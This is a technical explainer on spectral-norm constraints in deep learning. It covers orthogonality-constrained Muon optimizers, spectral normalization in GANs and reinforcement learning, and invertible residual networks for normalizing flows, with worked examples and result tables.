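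There are three common retractions. The polar retraction takes the matrix sign, which gives the nearest matrix on the manifold. The QR retraction goes through the rows in order, removing each row's overlap with the earlier rows and rescaling it to length 1. Its result depends on the order of the rows, but in the example it agrees with the polar retraction because the rows were already perpendicular. The Cayley retraction multiplies W by (I + ηB/2)⁻¹(I − ηB/2), where B is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. It goes directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, and in the example it gives a rotation by 5.72 degrees.

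Without the projection, a step can rotate the weights too far or in the wrong direction. Subtracting 0.1 times the raw gradient gives rows (0.9, −0.2) and (−0.4, 0.7). The polar retraction turns this into a clockwise rotation by 7.1 degrees, farther than intended. The QR retraction turns it into a counterclockwise rotation by 12.5 degrees, which raises the loss. Thinking Machines also prefers tangent steps because the learning rate then nearly equals the distance the weights move. The retraction changes that distance only by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate.

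### Manifold Muon

The projected gradient is the steepest direction if the Frobenius norm measures the size of a step. Muon limits the spectral norm instead. Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote the Thinking Machines post, combined this limit with the orthogonality constraint. The best update Δ is the solution to

minimize trace(GᵀΔ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ η and ΔWᵀ + WΔᵀ = 0,

where the trace is the change in the loss to first order and the bars stand for the spectral norm.

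Bernstein solved the case of square matrices in late 2024 and posed the rectangular case as an open problem. For a square matrix, it is enough to project the gradient onto the tangent space and take the matrix sign of the result, but for a rectangular matrix, the matrix sign can move the projected gradient out of that space.

Franz Louis Cesista proposed two heuristics, one of which alternates between the projection and the matrix sign. Jianlin Su then found an iterative solution, described in kexue.fm's *Steepest Descent on Manifolds*. Su compared the methods on an 8 × 4 example chosen to show their differences. For an update of spectral norm 1, Su's method lowered the loss by about 90 to first order, compared with about 70 and 80 for the two heuristics. On more random matrices, Su's method and the alternating heuristic gave very similar results within five to ten rounds.

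Bernstein's own solution, dual ascent, removes the tangent condition by changing the objective. Let S be any symmetric m × m matrix. For a tangent Δ, the trace of (SW)ᵀΔ is zero, so adding SW to the gradient does not change how tangent updates compare. Without the tangent condition, the remaining problem is the one that Muon already solves, and its answer is

Δ = −η · msign(G + SW).

For most choices of S, this update is not tangent. If it is, no other tangent update within the norm limit can do better, since it already beats every update within the limit, tangent or not, on an objective that ranks the tangent ones correctly. The task is therefore to find the right S:

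1. Start with some S, such as zero, and compute Φ = msign(G + SW).
2. Measure the violation of the tangent condition, sym(ΦWᵀ). Subtract a small multiple of it from S and recompute Φ. Repeat until the violation is close to zero.
3. Update the weights to W − ηΦ.
4. Retract them by taking the matrix sign.

In the 2 × 2 example, both singular values of the projected gradient equal 1, so manifold Muon takes the same step as before. If the gradient were ten times larger, the ordinary projected step would be ten times longer, but manifold Muon's step would stay the same.

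Thinking Machines compared manifold Muon with AdamW by training a small MLP on CIFAR-10 for three epochs, averaging over three random seeds and trying several weight decay settings for AdamW. Manifold Muon reached higher accuracy on both the training and the test images, and the singular values of the first weight matrix all ended close to 1, but each step took longer. The experiment was a check that the algorithm works. It did not include ordinary Muon, so it does not show whether the gain came from the orthogonal weights or from the spectral-norm updates.

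### An exact formula

*Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (Solonko, Molozhavenko and Rakhuba, 2026) gives a simple explicit solution to the rectangular problem, although Su had suspected that none existed. The solution starts from the fact that WB is tangent at W for any n × n skew-symmetric matrix B. The paper proves that every tangent matrix with spectral norm at most 1 can be written this way, using a B whose spectral norm is also at most 1. This needs proof because many different B give the same WB, and some of them have much larger norms. The proof shows that the part of B that has no effect on WB can always be chosen so that B's norm is no larger than WB's.

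One can therefore search over skew-symmetric matrices instead of tangent ones, and there a single matrix sign gives the answer:

Δ = −ηW · msign(skew(WᵀG)), where skew(X) = (X − Xᵀ)/2.

The formula needs no inner loop, but it takes the matrix sign of an n × n matrix, which is large if W is wide. When n is at least 2m, a QR decomposition reduces that matrix to 2m × 2m. Solonko and colleagues call the resulting algorithm Skewon. They proved that the smallest projected gradient over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, assuming a smooth loss, exact gradients and an exact matrix sign. They timed the update on small random matrices on a desktop processor but did not train a network.

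### Other manifolds

*iMuon* (Li, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) extends Muon to several manifolds by measuring each update with the manifold's own notion of distance. On the Stiefel manifold, it splits the update into a part within the space spanned by W's rows and a part perpendicular to that space, then limits the spectral norm of each part separately. This gives a simple formula with one matrix sign per part, but the combined update's spectral norm can reach √2 times the limit, so the formula solves a slightly looser problem than manifold Muon does.

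Li and colleagues ran their main experiments with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that adds matrices of fixed low rank to a model's existing weights and stores each one as a product of two thin factors. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged, but it changes the update that Muon makes when it treats the factors separately. It doesn't change iMuon's update of the product. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on nine language-understanding tasks. Without momentum, iMuon averaged 88.15 points, compared with 81.68 for Muon on separate factors. With momentum, as is normal in training, iMuon's lead shrank to 88.76 against 88.56, and a rescaled version of AdamW did better than both, with 89.01.

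### OrthMuon

Hu and colleagues' optimizer, OrthMuon, replaces the exact steepest step with one that takes less computation. It first computes Muon's usual update direction Z and then projects it to Z − sym(ZWᵀ)W. Because OrthMuon takes the matrix sign before projecting, the projection can remove part of the update. In the 2 × 2 example, the exact matrix sign of G is a reflection, and its projection is zero, so OrthMuon would not move the weights, while manifold Muon would turn them by 5.7 degrees. Such complete cancellation is very unlikely for large matrices.

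OrthMuon also has a cheaper retraction. Let A be the matrix after the step and let E = AAᵀ − I be its deviation from orthogonality. The polar retraction is (I + E)^(−1/2) A, and OrthMuon replaces the inverse square root with the first five terms of its power series:

W → (I − E/2 + 3E²/8 − 5E³/16 + 35E⁴/128) A.

This needs only matrix multiplication and addition. Because the step is tangent, E equals ΔΔᵀ exactly, so its size is the square of the step's spectral norm. The polynomial is accurate up to the fourth power of E, and the remaining error is of the order of the fifth power, or the tenth power of the step. The precise bound, for steps of norm 1 or less, is

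‖WWᵀ − I‖ ≤ (63/128) ‖Δ‖¹⁰.

For a step of norm 0.1, the error is at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Hu and colleagues calculate that the error stays below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic as long as the learning rate times Muon's scale factor is 0.12 or less. In their runs, this product was about 0.013 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix.

Rounding errors can still build up over thousands of steps. OrthMuon therefore applies an exact polar retraction at 50 evenly spaced steps during training, and it computes E in 32-bit arithmetic even if the program stores the weights in 16 bits. kexue.fm also recommends at least 32-bit arithmetic unless the program regularly restores orthogonality with the matrix sign function.

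### The cost of a step

Computing the matrix sign accounts for much of the arithmetic in all these methods. The table shows how many operations this takes for a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, assuming five standard Newton–Schulz iterations per computation. The counts exclude projections, QR decompositions and other products.

| Method | Matrix signs per step | Billions of operations | Steepest tangent step? |
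|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, no constraint | one, 1,024 × 4,096 | 97 | not applicable |
| OrthMuon | one, 1,024 × 4,096 | 97 | no |
| iMuon (Stiefel version) | one, 1,024 × 4,096, and one, 1,024 × 1,024 | 129 | of a looser problem |
| Skewon | one, 2,048 × 2,048 | 258 | yes |
| Manifold Muon, five rounds of dual ascent | seven, 1,024 × 4,096 | 676 | approximately |

Manifold Muon needs one matrix sign for each round of dual ascent, one for the final update and one for the retraction. According to kexue.fm, the retraction's matrix sign is usually unnecessary, because dividing the weights by √(1 + η²) has the same effect when the update has full rank. Skewon's operation count grows with the matrix dimensions at the same rate as Muon's, as Solonko and colleagues say, but for this shape its matrix sign alone takes almost three times as many operations. For square matrices, the exact update needs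 only one matrix sign of the same size as Muon's, so OrthMuon's shortcut reduces computation little there.

OrthMuon's projection and retraction add about 41 billion operations to the 97 billion in the table if the constraint covers the whole matrix. The overhead is much smaller if only rows within the same small block must be perpendicular. Hu and colleagues used this looser constraint for most of their language models. With blocks of up to 32 rows, OrthMuon was at most 1.8 percent slower than Muon at processing text in models with 360 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

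## Why does spectral normalization stabilise generative adversarial networks?

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns only from the gradient that comes back through the discriminator. That gradient becomes useless if the discriminator's output changes too sharply between real and generated images. Miyato and colleagues designed spectral normalization to prevent this by bounding the discriminator's Lipschitz constant. Later tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from keeping signals and gradients inside the discriminator at a workable size.

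### The two-network game

The generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower, the value of

average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z.

A toy example with one-number "images" shows how this goes wrong. Suppose every real image is the number 1, every generated image is 0, and D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − ½))), where k sets the steepness. Raising k makes the discriminator more accurate, but the gradient of the generator's loss, log(1 − D(x)), at the generated image has size k/(1 + e^(k/2)), which is 0.54 for k = 2, 0.0009 for k = 20 and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for k = 50. A nearly perfect discriminator therefore gives the generator almost no information about how to improve.

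In practice, most generators minimize −log D(G(z)) instead. The gradient in the toy case then has size k/(1 + e^(−k/2)), which is 1.5 for k = 2 and 20 for k = 20, so it grows with the steepness instead of vanishing.

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed that real GANs have the same problem. Real and generated images each fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and the two parts barely overlap, so a perfect discriminator exists whose gradient is zero almost everywhere on both. To test this, they froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. Within 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient fell by five orders of magnitude even in the best case. With the −log D loss, the gradients grew and became noisier, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

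### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) changed the discriminator's objective. The discriminator, called a critic, returns an unbounded score instead of a probability. It maximizes the average score of real images minus that of generated ones, but its Lipschitz constant must be at most 1. The largest difference it can achieve equals the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the generated images to make their distribution match the real one. In the toy case, the best critic is f(x) = x, whose slope is 1 everywhere, however long it trains.

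"Wasserstein GAN" limits the critic's Lipschitz constant by clipping every weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each update. The paper itself calls this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A high clipping limit slows the critic's training, and a low one makes gradients vanish in deep networks.

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed et al., 2017) tested three weight-clipping limits on 12-layer critics, and with each one the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also pushed the weights toward the ends of the allowed range, and the critics learned overly simple functions. One reason is that a clipped matrix reaches its largest possible spectral norm only when it has a single nonzero singular value, so a critic with steep slopes loses most of its features.

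Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. They added 10(‖∇D‖ − 1)² to the loss, where ∇D is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the image, taken at random points on the lines between real and generated images. They then trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures and rated the results by inception score, which is high when a separate classifier labels each image confidently and finds many different labels across the set. With the penalty, 189 scored at least 5, compared with 42 for the standard GAN.

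The gradient penalty controls the slope only at the sampled points, which move as the generator changes. It also takes an extra forward and backward pass. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, argued that pulling the slope toward exactly 1 is too strict and that a weaker penalty works better.

### How normalization changes the gradient

Spectral normalization acts on the weights, so it needs no sample points. The discriminator uses W̄ = W/σ in place of the weight matrix W, where σ is the estimated spectral norm of W.

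Because σ depends on W, the division also changes the gradient. Let A be the gradient of the discriminator's objective with respect to W̄, and let u and v be the output and input directions that belong to the largest singular value. A small change dW changes σ by uᵀ(dW)v, and the quotient rule then gives the gradient with respect to W:

(1/σ)(A − λuvᵀ),

where λ is the sum of the products of matching entries in A and W̄. When λ is positive, meaning that the discriminator could improve its objective by scaling up W̄, the second term damps the leading singular direction.

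For example, let W be a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, so that W̄ has entries 1 and 0.5. If A is the identity matrix, then λ = 1.5 and the gradient for W has diagonal entries −0.25 and 0.5. A training step therefore lowers the larger singular value and raises the smaller one, whereas without normalization it would raise both equally. Miyato and colleagues interpret this as a penalty that adapts to the data and keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

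"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" contrasts the method with weight normalization, which fixes the length of each row of a weight matrix. With fixed row lengths, the matrix reaches its largest spectral norm only if all its rows are parallel, so making it more sensitive to its input means using fewer features. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, so the others can rise to match it. The trained discriminators fit this explanation, since a few singular values dominated the first five layers with weight clipping or weight normalization, while the values were spread more broadly with spectral normalization.

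### Results on images

Miyato and colleagues compared the methods under six optimizer settings and reported each method's best result. The table gives inception scores and Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) for their standard convolutional network. The FID compares the statistics of real and generated images in a classifier's feature space, and a lower FID is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 inception score | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 inception score | STL-10 FID |
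|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalization | 6.84 | 34.7 | 7.16 | 73.4 |
| Layer normalization | 7.19 | 33.9 | 7.61 | 75.6 |
| Orthonormal penalty | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalization | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |
| Real images | 11.24 | 7.8 | 26.08 | 7.9 |

The orthonormal penalty, which pushes all singular values toward 1, matched spectral normalization on CIFAR-10 and beat it on STL-10. But it did worse when Miyato and colleagues widened the discriminator's last layers and when they used a residual network, where its FID on STL-10 was 42.4, against 40.1 for spectral normalization. The gradient penalty failed at high learning rates and momentum, where spectral normalization still worked. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization took 10 to 20 percent longer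 than weight normalization but much less time than the gradient penalty.

ImageNet was a harder test, with 1,000 classes of images at 128 × 128 pixels. GANs with no normalization or with layer normalization collapsed early in training. GANs trained with the orthonormal penalty stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while those with spectral normalization kept improving.

*A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) independently tuned and compared several methods on pictures of bedrooms and celebrity faces, and found broadly similar results. Spectral normalization gave better images than the gradient penalty and needed less tuning. In one case, getting an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty meant trying at least six settings, while spectral normalization reached a lower FID after two. Neither method made training fully stable.

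### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2020), in *Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs*, attribute the benefit to limits on the gradients of the discriminator's weights. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and the signal backpropagated from the output. If every layer has spectral norm at most 1 and there are no biases, the layer's input is no longer than the image vector x, and the backpropagated signal has length at most 1. The gradient's Frobenius norm is therefore at most ‖x‖, or a quarter of that if the discriminator ends in a sigmoid. In GANs trained on handwritten digits, some layers had extremely large gradients without normalization, but none did with it.

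A Lipschitz bound on the whole network would not be enough to limit the gradients for each layer's weights. If one layer multiplies its input by 100 and the next by 0.01, the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the gradient of its output with respect to the second layer's weight is 100 times the input.

Gradients can also vanish, either because large signals saturate the loss or because small weights shrink the signals. LeCun initialization, a standard way to choose random starting weights, avoids both by giving the weights of a neuron with n inputs a variance of 1/n. Spectral normalization has a similar effect. Limiting a matrix's spectral norm also limits its Frobenius norm, so the average squared entry of a normalized m × n matrix is at most 1/max(m, n). In most hidden convolutional layers, the larger dimension of the flattened kernel is the number of inputs, so this limit equals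 LeCun's variance.

This upper bound holds for any matrix, trained or random. Preventing vanishing gradients also requires a lower bound, which Lin and colleagues proved only for random Gaussian weights. The lower bound also doesn't determine the exact scale of the weights. For a random 3 × 3 kernel with 64 input and 64 output channels, the variance after normalization is about 1/1,024, compared with 1/576 under LeCun initialization.

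Lin and colleagues' best evidence comes from a stricter version of the method, which divides a convolution's weights by its true norm instead of the flattened kernel's. This gives a tighter Lipschitz bound, but on CIFAR-10 it made gradients vanish and images worse. The true norm is never smaller than the flattened one, so the stricter version makes every layer's weights smaller. When they multiplied the strictly normalized weights by 1.75, which compounds to a factor of about 50 over seven layers, image quality and gradients became similar to the original method's. The original version thus worked without tuning because its scale happened to suit the network, even though its Lipschitz bound was looser.

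Bidirectional scaled spectral normalization, an improved variant, averages the norms of two flattenings of the kernel, one for signals going forward and one for gradients going back. It then multiplies the weights by a constant, which adds another setting to tune. The variant lowered the FID from 31.4 to 26.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1 to 69.0 on ImageNet. Without the constant, the ImageNet run failed, with an FID of 265.

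Lin and colleagues say that gradient control is probably not the only reason the method works. They also found two separate ranges of scaling constants that worked well, which their theory does not explain. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), a thesis, supports part of their account. It reports that normalized discriminators avoided regions of the loss with very small or very large gradients, though this depended on the optimizer's settings.

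### Collapse at larger scale

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, used spectral normalization in both networks of BigGAN, a much larger model. Training on ImageNet still collapsed eventually, so they used copies of the model saved before the collapse. They tracked the singular values of the weights before normalization and found that some in the generator grew, then exploded at the collapse. Limiting those values did not prevent the collapse. A strong enough gradient penalty on the discriminator did, but it lowered the inception score by 20 to 45 percent. Training on JFT-300M, a far larger image collection, did not collapse, so the size of the dataset matters too.

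Spectral normalization also allows the smaller singular values to shrink. *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (2019) linked this to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. When mode collapse occurred, many singular values of the normalized discriminator matrices had dropped far below 1. Keeping these values from dropping prevented mode collapse in cases where spectral normalization had failed.

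### Current use

Some recent GANs use gradient penalties instead of spectral normalization. R3GAN, from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), scores real and generated images relative to each other and pulls the discriminator's gradient norm at both toward 0 instead of 1. This made many older stabilizing tricks unnecessary. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate embryo images, and *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) used the same kind of loss and penalties for its GAN baseline.

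Spectral normalization has also spread to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) applied it to C51, an agent that plays Atari games by predicting future rewards. Normalizing only the second-to-last layer raised C51's median score over 54 games from 182 to 248 percent of human level. Rainbow, which adds several other improvements to C51, scored 227 percent.

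Smoothness explains little of this gain. Normalizing every layer hurt performance, and agents with one or more normalized layers often had steeper value functions than agents with none, yet played better. Gogianu and colleagues also tested an unnormalized network, changing only its gradients, which they divided by the spectral norms of the weights. On a set of simplified Atari games, this recovered the full benefit of normalization.

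The optimizer, Adam (AdamW without weight decay), mostly cancels any rescaling of the gradients because it divides each gradient by its typical size. The cancellation is incomplete because Adam adds a small constant ε to that size before dividing. Dividing the gradients by the spectral norm therefore has the same effect as multiplying ε by the norm, so weights with small gradients take smaller steps as the norm grows. Multiplying ε by the norm directly worked about as well as dividing the gradients.

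## How does a bound on spectral norms make a residual network invertible?

A residual block computes y = x + g(x), where g is a short stack of layers. If g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, every output y comes from exactly one input x, which a simple iteration can find. Limiting the spectral norms of g's layers can guarantee that the constant is below 1. Spectral normalization worked well in GANs even though normalizing flattened kernels did not guarantee the intended Lipschitz bound, but a residual network may have no inverse if the bound fails.

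### Normalizing flows

The main use of such networks is in normalizing flows, generative models that, unlike GANs, can compute the probability density of any given image. A flow is an invertible function F that turns a data vector x into a vector z of the same length. Training makes the z vectors resemble samples from a standard normal distribution. To generate an image, the program draws a random z and applies the inverse of F. The density of x is given by

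log p(x) = log p_Z(F(x)) + log |det J_F(x)|,

where p_Z is the normal density and J_F is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of rates at which each output entry changes with each input entry. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F expands small volumes near x. If F(x) = 2x for a single number, F doubles the length of every interval, so the density at x is twice the normal density at 2x.

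Computing the determinant of a general d × d matrix takes about d³ operations, or 29 billion for the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image. Early flows such as Real NVP and Glow avoided this with coupling layers, which leave part of the vector unchanged and use it to scale and shift the rest. This makes the inverse and determinant easy to compute, but the split restricts what each layer can do. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) showed that nearly ordinary residual blocks could replace coupling layers.

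### The fixed-point inverse

Some residual blocks have no inverse. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives the example g(x) = 2 ReLU(−x), which has Lipschitz constant 2. Here x + g(x) = |x|, so 3 and −3 have the same output. Even a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not guarantee an inverse, since g(x) = ReLU(−x) gives x + g(x) = ReLU(x), which sends every negative number to zero.

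Now suppose that g has Lipschitz constant L < 1. Inverting the block means finding an x that satisfies x = y − g(x). Start from x = y and repeat

x ← y − g(x).

If x* is a solution, each step changes the error from x − x* to g(x*) − g(x), which is at most L times as long. The same argument rules out a second solution, because the distance between two solutions would have to be at most L times itself. Each step is also at most L times as long as the one before, so the iteration always converges. Since g is continuous, the limit satisfies the equation, so a solution always exists. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem applied to a residual block.

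For example, if g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the iteration gives 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, which approach the solution, 2. Shrinking the error by a factor of 100,000 takes 17 steps with L = 0.5, but can take 110 steps with L = 0.9 and 570 with L = 0.98.

Behrmann and colleagues used three convolutions per block and limited the spectral norm of each to a chosen value c. Their activation functions never have a slope above 1, so L is at most c³, or 0.73 for c = 0.9. Running 5 to 20 steps per block reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with no visible error. The same iteration failed on an unconstrained network trained on CIFAR-10, although it happened to work on one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). The constrained network's classification error on CIFAR-10 was 6.78 percent at c = 0.9 and 8.71 percent at c = 0.5, compared with 6.69 percent without the constraint.

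### Making sure the bound holds

The proof uses the true spectral norms, but the training program only estimates them. Behrmann and colleagues ran power iteration on the full convolution instead of the flattened kernel, and scaled the weights down whenever the estimate exceeded c. Since power iteration underestimates the norm, the gap between c and 1 serves as a safety margin. With c = 0.9, the block stays invertible as long as the estimates are less than 10 percent too low. With c = 0.98, the margin is only 2 percent.

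After training, they computed the singular values of every convolution with a Fourier transform. All were below 1 in the constrained networks, while about two thirds of the layers in the unconstrained ones had a spectral norm above 1.

Another option is to limit the Frobenius norm, which is quick to compute exactly and never smaller than the spectral norm. *Reversible Residual Normalization Alleviates Spatio-Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this limit in a forecasting network. The guarantee no longer depends on an estimate, but the constraint is much tighter for a large matrix, whose Frobenius norm can be many times its spectral norm.

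### The truncated log-determinant

The bound on g also makes the determinant easier to estimate. Let J be the Jacobian of g, so that the Jacobian of the block is I + J. The spectral norm of J is at most L, and for L < 1 the series

log det(I + J) = tr(J) − tr(J²)/2 + tr(J³)/3 − …

converges, where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The program never has to write out J. If v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of vᵀJᵏv equals tr(Jᵏ), and backpropagation can multiply a vector by J for about the cost of evaluating g.

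Behrmann and colleagues truncated the series after five terms for CIFAR-10 and ten for MNIST. Truncation introduces a bias that grows with L. If J is 0.5 times the identity matrix, five terms give 0.407 per dimension, while the true value is 0.405. If J is 0.9 times the identity, five terms give 0.692, while the true value is 0.642.

Researchers usually report densities in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of entries in x. This is roughly the number of bits per color value that an ideal compression program based on the model would need, so lower is better. An uncompressed image takes 8. The error of 0.05 in the second example is 0.07 bits per dimension from a single block, which is as large as many differences between competing models. The bias in Behrmann and colleagues' networks was much smaller, below 0.001 bits per dimension with five to ten terms.

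In *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with the truncated series, and the bias became severe. Within 50 epochs the estimate had fallen below 0.8 bits per dimension, while the true value fluctuated between 3.66 and 4.78, because training had increased the truncation error instead of the likelihood.

### Residual Flows

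Chen and colleagues removed the bias by stopping the series at a random point. Suppose the program tosses a coin after each term and stops at the first tail. It reaches the k-th term with probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, so it multiplies that term by 2ᵏ⁻¹. This weighting compensates for the runs that stop early, so the average over many runs approaches the full infinite sum. Their Residual Flow always computes two terms before it starts tossing, and it computes four terms per estimate on average.

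The estimate is right on average but can be noisy. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invertible Monotone Operators for Normalizing Flows* that its variance can become infinite when L exceeds some value below 1. For a fair coin, the worst-case threshold is 1/√2, or about 0.71, because beyond that the multipliers grow faster than the squared terms shrink. Chen and colleagues set c to 0.98, which allows L to reach 0.94, but they trained without tuning the stopping rule, so the powers of J presumably shrank faster than in the worst case. For testing, they computed 20 terms before allowing a random stop, which made the noise negligible.

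They also changed the activation function. The likelihood depends on the network's slopes, so its gradient depends on how those slopes change. The ELU, which Behrmann and colleagues had used, reaches its maximum slope of 1 only where it is a straight line, so its slope doesn't change there. The replacement, LipSwish, is x · sigmoid(βx)/1.1 with a learned β. It still curves where its slope is close to 1, and dividing by 1.1 keeps the slope from exceeding 1. With the unbiased estimator, replacing ELU with LipSwish lowered the CIFAR-10 result from 3.32 to 3.28 bits per dimension.

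The table compares flows of the time. FFJORD transforms its input by solving a differential equation, and Flow++ is an improved coupling model.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real NVP | 1.06 | 3.49 | 4.28 |
| Glow | 1.05 | 3.35 | 4.09 |
| FFJORD | 0.99 | 3.40 | – |
| Flow++ | – | 3.29 | – |
| Invertible residual network | 1.06 | 3.45 | – |
| Residual Flow | 0.97 | 3.28 | 4.01 |

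The Residual Flow had the best score in each column, with 25 million parameters on CIFAR-10 compared with Glow's 44 million. Flow++ did better on CIFAR-10, at 3.09, when it used a learned method of adding noise to the whole-number pixel values, but Chen and colleagues left that method out of their comparison. The Residual Flow's better densities did not make its images better than those of GANs. Its FID on CIFAR-10 was 46.4, about the same as Glow's, while a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty had 36.4.

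### Exploding inverses

An inverse can exist and still be hard to compute accurately. Two inputs a distance D apart have outputs at least (1 − L)D apart, because g can cancel at most LD of the difference. The inverse of a block can therefore stretch distances by up to 1/(1 − L), which is 10 for L = 0.9. For 100 such blocks the bound is 10¹⁰⁰, so a rounding error in the output could in principle grow by that factor.

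Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that inverses failed in practice in coupling models such as Glow. A coupling layer can multiply an entry by a number close to zero, and the inverse then divides by that number. They took models trained on CIFAR-10, passed other images through them, and tried to recover the images from the outputs. Glow gave infinite errors for every image of random noise, 37 percent of texture images and 25 percent of photographs of places. The Residual Flow gave no infinite errors on any of the eight datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, Glow's reconstructions were more accurate, with an average error of 0.00006 compared with 0.03 for the Residual Flow.

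The Lipschitz constraint thus made the inverse more reliable, although the worst-case bound for a deep network is too large to explain why. In the worst case, every block would compress the same direction as much as the constraint allows. Training discourages this because the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's singular values, so a singular value near zero sharply lowers the likelihood. However, training has this effect only at the training images.

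### Why flows need many blocks

The constraint also limits each block to stretching distances by less than a factor of 2, so a flow that has to stretch some region by a factor of 1,000 needs at least ten blocks. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Implicit Normalizing Flows* that if the target function stretches all distances in a ball of radius r by at least a factor of M, a flow with k blocks is off by at least r(M − 2ᵏ)/2 somewhere in the ball.

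Large stretching factors are common because a normal distribution is a single connected cloud. If the data form two separate clusters, a continuous invertible map can't split the cloud, so it has to stretch part of it into a thin bridge between them. Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) showed in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* that the Lipschitz constant of the flow or its inverse must then grow without limit as the fit improves. On POWER, a small tabular dataset, a Residual Flow with 10 blocks had an average log-likelihood of −2.73, and one with 100 blocks had 0.48. Adding a random variable to each layer, which selects one map from a continuous family, raised the 10-block result to 1.60. With this change, the density could no longer be computed exactly and had to be estimated.

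With enough blocks, residual flows can still get close to any target distribution in a weaker sense. *Universal Approximation of Residual Flows in Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) proves this for a distance that compares averages of smooth functions under the flow's distribution and the target.

### Getting more from each block

*Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai, 2021) kept the constraint but made g more flexible. Each layer in its g passes on a copy of its input alongside the new features. If the two parts have Lipschitz bounds K₁ and K₂, the combination has the bound √(K₁² + K₂²), so dividing the layer's output by this number brings the bound back to 1. The model had slightly fewer parameters than the Residual Flow and scored 3.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.28 for the Residual Flow.

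Lu and colleagues' implicit flow follows a residual block with the inverse of another one. The inverse can stretch distances by a factor of 1/(1 − L), which grows without limit as L approaches 1. But the gain on CIFAR-10 was small, from 3.469 to 3.452 bits per dimension for small models with c = 0.9. Ahn and colleagues' explanation is that, for a fixed L, the inverse of a residual block is always another residual block multiplied by 1/(1 − L²), so an ordinary flow can get the same effect by learning a scale factor. Lu and colleagues' theorem is still correct because it allows L to come arbitrarily close to 1, but in practice the noisy determinant estimate keeps L from getting that close.

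Ahn and colleagues based their own design on the observation that L < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for an inverse. For example, if g(x) = 5x, the block computes 6x, which is easy to invert. Their Monotone Flow defines y by the equation x − y = G(x + y), where G has Lipschitz constant L < 1. In one dimension with L = 0.9, the slope of a residual block can range from 0.1 to 1.9, a ratio of 19, while the slope of a monotone block can range from 1/19 to 19, a ratio of 361. No rescaling of a residual block can match that ratio. The model reached 3.215 on CIFAR-10. About two thirds of its gain over the invertible DenseNet came from the new block, and the rest came from a new activation function. The drawback is that computing the output now requires iteration, as computing the inverse does.

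### Recent work

*Lecture Notes on Normalizing Flows for Lattice Quantum Field Theories* (2025) presents residual flows in its chapter on continuous flows and notes that deep ones have the practical drawback of needing a separate determinant for every block. Much of the recent work on invertible residual networks deals with inverse problems, such as recovering an image from noisy measurements, and doesn't need densities. In these problems, the bound of 1/(1 − L) limits how much the noise can change the result. *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024) reports results on two such tasks on par with U-Nets, a leading type of network for image reconstruction that usually lacks this guarantee.

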